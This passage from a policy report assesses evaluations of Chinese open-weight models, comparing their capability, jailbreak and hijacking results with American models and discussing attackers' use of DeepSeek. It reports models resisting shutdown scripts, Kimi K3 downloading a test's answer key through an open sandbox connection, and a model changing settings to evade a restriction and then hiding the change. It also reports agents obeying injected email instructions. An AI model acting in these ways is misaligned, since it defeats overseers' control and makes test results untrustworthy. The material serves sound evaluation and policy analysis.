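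A filter that blocks questions about attacks can also block people investigating one. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful for the forensic work. This supports the claim that open models help defenders, but it doesn't show that the help outweighs what attackers gain. Developers could also give trusted investigators less restricted access to a closed model without releasing its weights.

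TC260 wants to match safeguards to risk, which it grades by where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people use it. A company running its own chatbot knows all three, but one that publishes weights can measure only capability and cannot know in advance where or how widely people will use the model. Such a company would have to grade the release by its worst plausible use or leave the grading to each user. The companies say little about this choice when they publicly explain why they release open weights.

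The framework opens by making AI innovation the first priority, limited by the need to prevent serious risks. It does not require developers to test for shutdown resistance or withhold weights. Binding rules may come first for AI agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, founder of the safety organisation Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

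Such a standard could reach open models through the businesses that build agents with them. A Chinese company that sells an agent based on Kimi K3.1 Pro might have to include a working off switch. A criminal who runs the same weights would leave the switch out, so it would still matter whether the model itself tends to resist being stopped.

### Red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

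The closest Chinese equivalent to the policies promised in Seoul is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. This voluntary guide for developers covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm, as well as dangers from the model itself, such as deception and copying itself without permission.

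For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should add safeguards and control who can use the model and how. Above the red line, it should stop deployment or development.

A model between the two lines needs controls that a public download does not have, so a developer that strictly followed the framework could release weights only for models below the yellow line. It would also need to leave a margin below that line, because people can make a model more capable by training it further after release.

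## US government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

The yellow and red lines in the Chinese framework are useful only if somebody measures how close a model comes to them. On 30 September 2025 the US government published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against the best American models by any government agency.

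A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an American journal on law and policy, that he saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then languished inside the government. People who had downloaded R1 waited about eight months for both the government's findings and DeepSeek's own safety evaluation in *Nature*.

### Capability and cost

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

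Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The results therefore apply to the downloaded models, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have used them through a hosted service.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks. It includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested two months later and compared with the earlier models.

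| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

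NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model. Opus 4 repaired 66.7% of the software problems and V3.1 repaired 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84% more tasks than V3.1. NIST compared V3.1 with whichever American model did best on each benchmark, though V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics and, narrowly, in science.

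Low cost is one of DeepSeek's main selling points, but CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. According to Ticong, CAISI counted the full cost of finishing the work, including retries and tool use. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs 3 million to finish a job costs more than one that charges $2 and needs 1 million. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI paired V3.1 with a small American model to match their abilities, and acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. Costs also differ for an organisation that runs the weights on its own machines.

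### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong reports ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%, perhaps because the ranges separate models or types of request that NIST's figures combine.

NIST's summary does not give the number of requests these percentages are based on, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Even with 50 requests, chance would typically move either figure by less than 4 points. DeepSeek's evaluation in *Nature* also found that R1 was easier to jailbreak than its rivals, by a factor of up to three. CAISI's two figures differ by a factor of nearly 12, though the models, prompts and rivals were different.

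The other security test measured agent hijacking, in which an agent follows malicious instructions contained in the material it is working on. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails might tell the agent to send her login code to a stranger. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials.

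| Result | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes when attacked | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Wrote phishing emails when attacked | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% |

The last two rows, from Ticong and Daily Security Review, give a better sense of the danger than the twelvefold average, which depends heavily on how low the American rates are. The ratio is about nine for login codes and can't be calculated for phishing, because the American figure is zero.

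That zero also applies only to the attacks CAISI tried. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every one, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attack success rates differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the stronger models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse.

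### What the American open-weight model shows

Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, helps show whether openness caused DeepSeek's poor results. In the jailbreak test, the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests, while gpt-oss and the American frontier models did not. Publishing weights therefore doesn't by itself make a model comply with such requests, and a developer can train a model to resist a common jailbreak before releasing it.

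The hijacking result is less clear. CAISI found that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, a weaker claim than the twelvefold gap it found between DeepSeek and the frontier models. Some of that gap may therefore reflect a general difference between the best closed models and open ones. CAISI also tested only one American open model, and OpenAI may have taken more care with gpt-oss than other developers take with theirs.

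Refusal rates reveal little about marginal risk, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss for this danger before releasing it. They fine-tuned the model on selected data to make it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, and gave it tools such as a web browser. They then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

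The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. On tests related to biological weapons, it matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open models. OpenAI used Chinese releases as the baseline for judging what its own release would add.

If an attacker retrains the models to remove their refusals, the difference between 8% and 94% in CAISI's results largely disappears, and the models differ mainly in skill. gpt-oss scored higher than V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 on both cyber benchmarks in the table. A retrained gpt-oss could therefore have been more useful to a hacker than any of the three DeepSeek models, even though it refused more often before retraining.

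An attacker without the skill to retrain a model would find DeepSeek more convenient, but other people also publish models without refusals. Hartford, who attacks the evaluation in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, mentions there that he makes uncensored models. The 94% figure is a good measure of how much help a careless or unskilled criminal could get from an unmodified model, but it overstates how much DeepSeek's release added to the help already available.

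This argument doesn't apply to hijacking, because the victim is the person running the agent, who has no reason to make it easier to attack. A shop that builds an email assistant on V3.1 has this weakness no matter what other models criminals can download. The hijacking results therefore reduce the benefit in a net-benefit justification, since cheap access is worth less if the user has to pay for extra protection.

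Users can also train a model to be safer. Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. Outside developers could not have made this version without R1's weights. The success rate is Huawei's own claim, and users benefit only if they know the safer version exists and choose it.

More refusals are not always better, either. Assumptions about national origin and guardrails can hide a model's value for defence, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published after Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in. CAISI mostly avoided this ambiguity in its jailbreak test by using overtly malicious requests, which few legitimate defenders would make.

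### Political answers

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American ones. For V3.1 the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to Ticong.

CAISI ran the weights itself, so this behaviour came from the models, as one would expect from China's content rules, and not from a filter in China.

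CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish newspaper using the model might therefore never notice the problem. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with V3.1's.

### Later evaluations, and where CAISI tested safeguards

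CAISI's later reports on Chinese models mostly measured skill. The table shows which kinds of test it reported for DeepSeek and Kimi models.

| Published | Models | Skill | Refusals or jailbreaks | Hijacking | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | No | No |
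| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, as comparisons for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | V4 only | Yes | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber only | Only whether it attempted cyberattack tasks | No | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss had at the same age. This weakens the idea that releasing a strong model's weights guarantees attention, although download counts leave out people who use the model through hosting companies.

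For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

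CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12 times V4's, so it would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

The gap came mainly from a few kinds of work. V4 was within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics test, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on translating programs between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles. CAISI kept the programming test private, and few outsiders had seen the puzzles. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were about two months old, but an independent tester found a lag of about eight months.

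CAISI's eight-month lag is also twice Epoch AI's four-month estimate for the best open models, which fits Epoch's warning about private tests. If CAISI is right, defenders have more time to prepare. The two estimates use different models and benchmarks, so neither rules out the other.

V4 did better on cost than V3.1 had. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model with similar ability and prices. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Outside testing therefore supported DeepSeek's claim to offer cheap AI more strongly in 2026 than in 2025.

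The V4 report gave no results on refusals or hijacking. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested both, with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as comparison models. The refusal test for cyber misuse had 30 clearly malicious requests, and CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. The hijacking test delivered each of four malicious tasks by email, calendar event and document, and CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination.

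GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks, and CAISI judged it probably more robust than the other open-weight models. This implies that V4 and K2.6 were easier to hijack, at least by some of the attacks. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though far more than the American ones. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. A model can refuse a request that states a criminal purpose and still do the same work when the request looks like an ordinary technical exercise.

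CAISI ran V4, K2.6 and GLM-5.2 without added filters because a person hosting them privately would have none. It tested the American closed models with their usual filters. This is the right comparison for a customer choosing between products, but it can't separate the effects of the models' training from those of the filters. CAISI also warned that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, for example by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration. It therefore described its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

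The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, focused their tests of Kimi K3 on cyber skill. They gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and asked it to build working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

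The institutes also tested K3 in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had a deliberate route through the network, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

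The institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full skill. Ordinary customers can't do that, so a filtered American model might help an attacker less than K3, even though it is more skilled. That makes K3's release riskier than its lag alone suggests. The scores also predate K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot reported 74.7 in October on a test of the same name. Moonshot's set-up may have differed from the institutes', but the increase is large enough to make the July result a poor guide to the newer model.

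### Objections to CAISI's conclusions

Hartford called the September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the work, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also has an institutional interest, since its listed duties include protecting American technology from burdensome foreign rules and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Axios quoted a Republican congressman who hoped the report would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

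The language around the evaluation was political. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the term "adversary AI" to the report, and the term appears in Lutnick's statement in NIST's announcement. CAISI itself was more cautious. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it described the results as preliminary and not an endorsement of any developer.

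Even if CAISI has a motive to find fault with Chinese models, the rates it measured could still be right. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test pointed in the same direction, and CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese models, including V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The stronger concern is that an agency can report every number accurately and still choose which models to test and when to publish, as the delay over R1 suggests.

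Hartford also complained that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can check. This trade-off is hard to avoid because developers can train on public questions, a risk illustrated by V4's weaker scores on unseen tests. CAISI said it had chosen its benchmarks for V4 in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to confirm that it was running the model correctly. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, critics can run public jailbreak and hijacking tests on the same weights, and Hartford could have supported his case with figures from such tests.

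Hartford's objection to the choice of reference models is half right. He wrote that CAISI made no comparison with other open models and asked why it had left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon. CAISI did include gpt-oss, an open model that Hartford elsewhere in the essay called "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving a rate. But adding Llama and Mistral would have shown whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or gpt-oss unusually strong. He also wanted tests of early American models such as GPT-3. Those would help show whether DeepSeek's safety training was normal for its stage of development, but would be little use to a company choosing a model in 2025.

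The report's mixture of subjects is a more serious problem. NIST's headline findings covered performance, cost, security and adoption, and the announcement treated weakness in each as a reason for worry. But a less capable model gives attackers less help, so poor performance is a reason to worry less about open weights. High cost is a reason not to buy a model and has little to do with security. The mixture is explained by CAISI's assignment under the Action Plan, which included foreign competition and influence as well as security flaws. Readers can consider the hijacking and jailbreak results separately.

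Hartford considers the political answers a predictable result of Chinese training data and censorship law, and says CAISI should have tested American models for American bias. The American models answered the same questions, but questions about Chinese politics can't be used to find where those models repeat the US government's version of events. The results are reasonable evidence about DeepSeek's bias on Chinese subjects, but not that American models are neutral in general.

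Finally, Hartford accused NIST of conflating three ways of using DeepSeek: through its own service, where prompts go to China, through another host, and on the user's own computer. He is right that a local copy does not send data to DeepSeek, and that the report contained no evidence of a hidden backdoor. He invited readers to run the weights and monitor their network traffic, saying they would find none. That test works for a model that only answers questions, but an agent with access to email and the web can run on its owner's computer and still send her passwords to a stranger if it obeys a malicious message. Hartford also advised developers to add their own safeguards, including a filter such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

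## Tests by security firms, the UK institute and Chinese evaluators

Security companies, a British institute and two Beijing safety organisations have also tested Chinese open-weight models. Hartford's suspicion of CAISI's motives is harder to apply to these testers because they are outside the US government. The security companies also have an interest, since they sell protection against the faults they report, but the Beijing organisations have nothing obvious to gain from an American ban on DeepSeek.

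### Early tests of R1

Cisco, the American networking company, published its test of R1 at the end of January 2025, within two weeks of the model's release. Its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each. The program found one for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50. Fortune (2025) reported that R1's answers included misinformation, chemical recipes and instructions for cybercrime.

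Cisco's 50 requests are enough to show that R1 was weak, because a perfect result would have occurred less than one time in 20 if the true success rate had been below about 94%. But the rate counts a request as a success if the program finds any jailbreak for it. If each try worked one time in five and the program could try ten times, it would succeed on 89% of requests (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though the model refused most of the individual attempts. Cisco's figure is therefore not comparable with the 94% that CAISI measured for a later version of R1 with a single common jailbreak.

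R1 did worst of all the models in the test. SecurityWeek reports that attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the others. The model with the 96% rate resisted only two more of the 50 requests than R1 did. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Its test compared finished models, so it could not rule out the simpler explanation that DeepSeek had put little work into refusals. Cisco also did not say whether it ran the downloaded weights or used a hosted service with filters.

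In November 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) published a study of a fault that jailbreak tests would miss. Its researchers ran R1's raw weights, without DeepSeek's filters, and gave the model 50 coding tasks involving, for example, databases and encryption. They wrote 121 versions of each task, changing only an irrelevant detail, the customer the code was for. Some versions mentioned places or groups politically sensitive in China. They sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested.

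R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers (about 48 of 250) when the prompt included no such detail, and in 27.2% (68 of 250) when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and with 120 versions of the prompt compared with the baseline, a few such gaps are likely even if the wording has no effect. The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

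R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain names with something negative and that this had affected its code, but it could not confirm this.

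This fault would harm R1's own users, such as a charity for Uyghurs that asks it to build a website. CrowdStrike could trace the fault to the model because it had the weights. With access only to DeepSeek's app, it could not have ruled out a filter as the cause. This supports the claim that openness helps outside researchers.

### FAR.AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported tests of V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, in May, the month after its release. The researchers, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, used DeepSeek's own API, so any filters on that service were running. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but when the researchers used three simple kinds of attack, it complied in 98% to 100% of cases in every field.

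They did not publish the number of requests behind these rates. Two of the three attacks had an overall rate of 99.6%. If that is a plain average, it implies more than 200 requests, because one failure in a smaller set would have lowered the rate further. None of the attacks needed much skill. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, which worked on V4 Pro without changes.

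China's standard for public chatbots requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. V4 Pro refused every direct request, which suggests that it could pass such a test, yet anyone who had found the old jailbreak could get past its refusals. Even when jailbroken, V4 Pro kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Struppek and colleagues stress that nobody can repair released weights, but they found the weakness on DeepSeek's own service, which the company could have repaired at any time. DeepSeek had evidently not used this main safety advantage of hosting a model, at least against this jailbreak. An attacker who wanted only V4 Pro's answers would have gained little except privacy by downloading the model, so releasing the weights added less risk than it would have if the filters had worked.

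Like the jailbreak tests in the Kimi K2 report, the study measured whether the model would answer, but not how much its answers would help an attacker.

### The British estimate of the cyber lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. The institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

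The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw. The easiest tasks were suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. The institute also ran each model ten times on a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It later used the same exercise to test Kimi K3.

| Model | Closest match on the short tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
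|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | | | about $85 |

V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of the open models. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of these models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. The network result is weaker evidence than the short-task results because it draws on fewer exercises. It also doesn't show whether a model that stalls can't carry out a step or has lost track of a long plan.

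At the developers' advertised prices, $1,000 pays for 11 runs with either Opus model and about 840 with V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs vary. The extra runs would help an attacker if V4 Pro failed by chance, but not if every run included a step it could not do. Liang Wenfeng presents low prices as one of DeepSeek's main benefits, but they also make repeated attacks cheap.

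The institute's estimate only shows that open models had caught up with closed ones released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill the institute had recorded, and the institute warned that open models might not match these jumps after the same delay. Kimi K3 partly closed the gap in July. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

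K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. This shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two institutes also rated K3's general cyber skill from a single set of 41 tasks, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

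### The Kimi K3 sandbox incident

According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company, tested K3 using free software that the British institute, AISI, publishes. AISI was not involved in the test. News reports in August 2026 misleadingly described K3 as having broken out of a test environment belonging to AISI, and Ding and Anderson repeated this description in November. An AISI representative said the software had no inherent vulnerability and blamed the way Frontier had configured it. The representative also said the company had offered no evidence or wider detail for its claims.

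Frontier was testing K3's ability to defend systems in a sandbox that should have had no internet connection. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that a configuration error had left one open. K3 detected the connection, downloaded the test's answer key from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and read the solution. It did not attack anyone, unlike the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations that summer.

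Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, who had also worked on Cisco's test of R1, argued that K3 was still a serious concern because anyone could download it, whereas the American models were either unreleased or had safeguards that their testers had deliberately weakened. He called K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident doesn't support that description, because copying a file over an open connection takes little hacking skill. The institutes' exploit tests are much better evidence of K3's ability to attack other people's computers.

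The incident is some evidence of how K3 behaves as an agent. Moonshot had warned customers at launch that the model might make unexpected decisions when it met an obstacle, and taking the answer key fits that warning. But one event from one test doesn't show how often K3 does such things or whether it does them more than other models.

Frontier also concluded that if any developer's model can fetch the answers, its high score reflects a leak in the test. The company recommended blocking network access by default and checking what a model did as well as whether it got the right result. The reliability of published scores for coding and cyber tasks, including those that developers report for their own models, depends on whether testers took these precautions.

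### Two Chinese tests of resistance to shutdown

Reuters reported on 27 October 2026 that Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had found a DeepSeek model interfering with software meant to shut it down. Another Beijing organisation, Concordia AI, reported a similar result about a month later. The headline figures, 39% and 40%, come from different tests of different models.

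| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 October 2026 | Late November 2026 |
| Model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Guardrails | Whatever DeepSeek applies to its public API | Tested with and without the provider's filters |
| Interfered with shutdown | 39% after a warning, 2.56% when told to allow it | 40% without filters, 12% with them |

The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita describes Fangcun's test in *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. The model solved mathematical problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that moving to the next problem would start a script that shut the model down. The model could accept this or change the script and carry on. The explanation from Fangcun's researchers, quoted in The Straits Times, was that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".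 They did not conclude that the model consciously wanted to survive.

The model's interference fell from 39% of cases to 2.56% when the researchers told it outright to allow the shutdown. The lower rate equals one case in 39, so the number of trials may have been small, but the drop is too large to be chance unless there were very few.

The shutdown test was one of 34 evaluations, and the model did well on many of the others. Fangcun found it safer than earlier V4 versions in tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. The researchers also saw more worrying behaviour. In one long task the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite an instruction to leave it alone. In others it changed a computer's settings to get around a restriction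 and then restored them, so that a later inspection might find nothing wrong.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and interfere more than it would in ordinary use.

Concordia's result comes from news reports. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the two rates, and Ynet, an Israeli news site, identifies the model as V4 Pro. Ynet reports that DeepSeek commissioned the test, which would be unusual for a Chinese developer, but no second source confirms this. According to Ynet, Concordia found that the model had only limited ability to deceive or copy itself. This makes the shutdown result less alarming, because a model that resists shutdown is most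 dangerous if it can also do those things.

The comparison between 40% and 12% is the most direct evidence in these tests of how much protection is lost when a model is downloaded. DeepSeek's filters removed about 70% of the interference on its hosted service, and a company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines without adding any protection would face the higher rate. The company can write its own instructions, though, and in Fangcun's test a plain order to permit shutdown worked better than DeepSeek's filters did in Concordia's. If V4 Pro responds in the same way, which nobody seems to have shown, a careful user could recover most of the lost protection with a sentence or two of instructions.

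That remedy works only if the user wants the agent to stop when told. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that training a model to behave well is not enough and that somebody also has to monitor it while it works. With downloaded weights, whoever runs the model has to do that monitoring. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, considered this openness an advantage because independent researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but Fangcun itself used only the public API.

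### Attackers using DeepSeek models

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do with these models. On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike reported actual use by a hacking group linked to China, which the company calls VAPOR PANDA. The group had begun using a tool named ARTEX on 17 October, mainly with a DeepSeek model. In 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

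ARTEX is a harness, software that lets a language model act as an agent. It gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A person directed it throughout, giving instructions in Mandarin.

CrowdStrike told the news outlet CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That number includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the network, such as installing a backdoor, at nine organisations. Nine is the safer figure for serious harm, though the true number is probably higher.

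The attackers mainly gained speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review quotes CrowdStrike's view that the breadth of the campaign probably let a single operator attack more targets at once than manual work would allow. One of Google's threat researchers called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human control, according to iTnews.

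Other groups had been using DeepSeek for months. According to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI. The firm had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek to write attack code and map a target's websites. In one of its three examples, an attack on a Taiwanese company's email, TeamT5 could identify DeepSeek only as the likely model.

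### How much harm the open models added

These reports show that attackers use DeepSeek, but its marginal risk depends on what the same attackers would have done without it, and they had alternatives. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and VAPOR PANDA used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The security firm CyCraft found that a small Chinese company selling hacking tools had used ChatGPT, a closed model, during an attack on a Western think tank.

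But the hackers' preference for DeepSeek suggests that the alternatives were worse for them. Charles Li of TeamT5 said that Western models were highly sought after but that their stricter guardrails took much more effort to bypass. DeepSeek's guardrails were weak, and its models were cheap.

ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. At the rates AISI estimated for its simulated attacks, that would cost roughly $17 with V4 Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, the totals would be about $3,300 and $240,000. A government-backed group could afford either amount, but a small gang that expects most of its attacks to fail might try fewer targets at the higher price.

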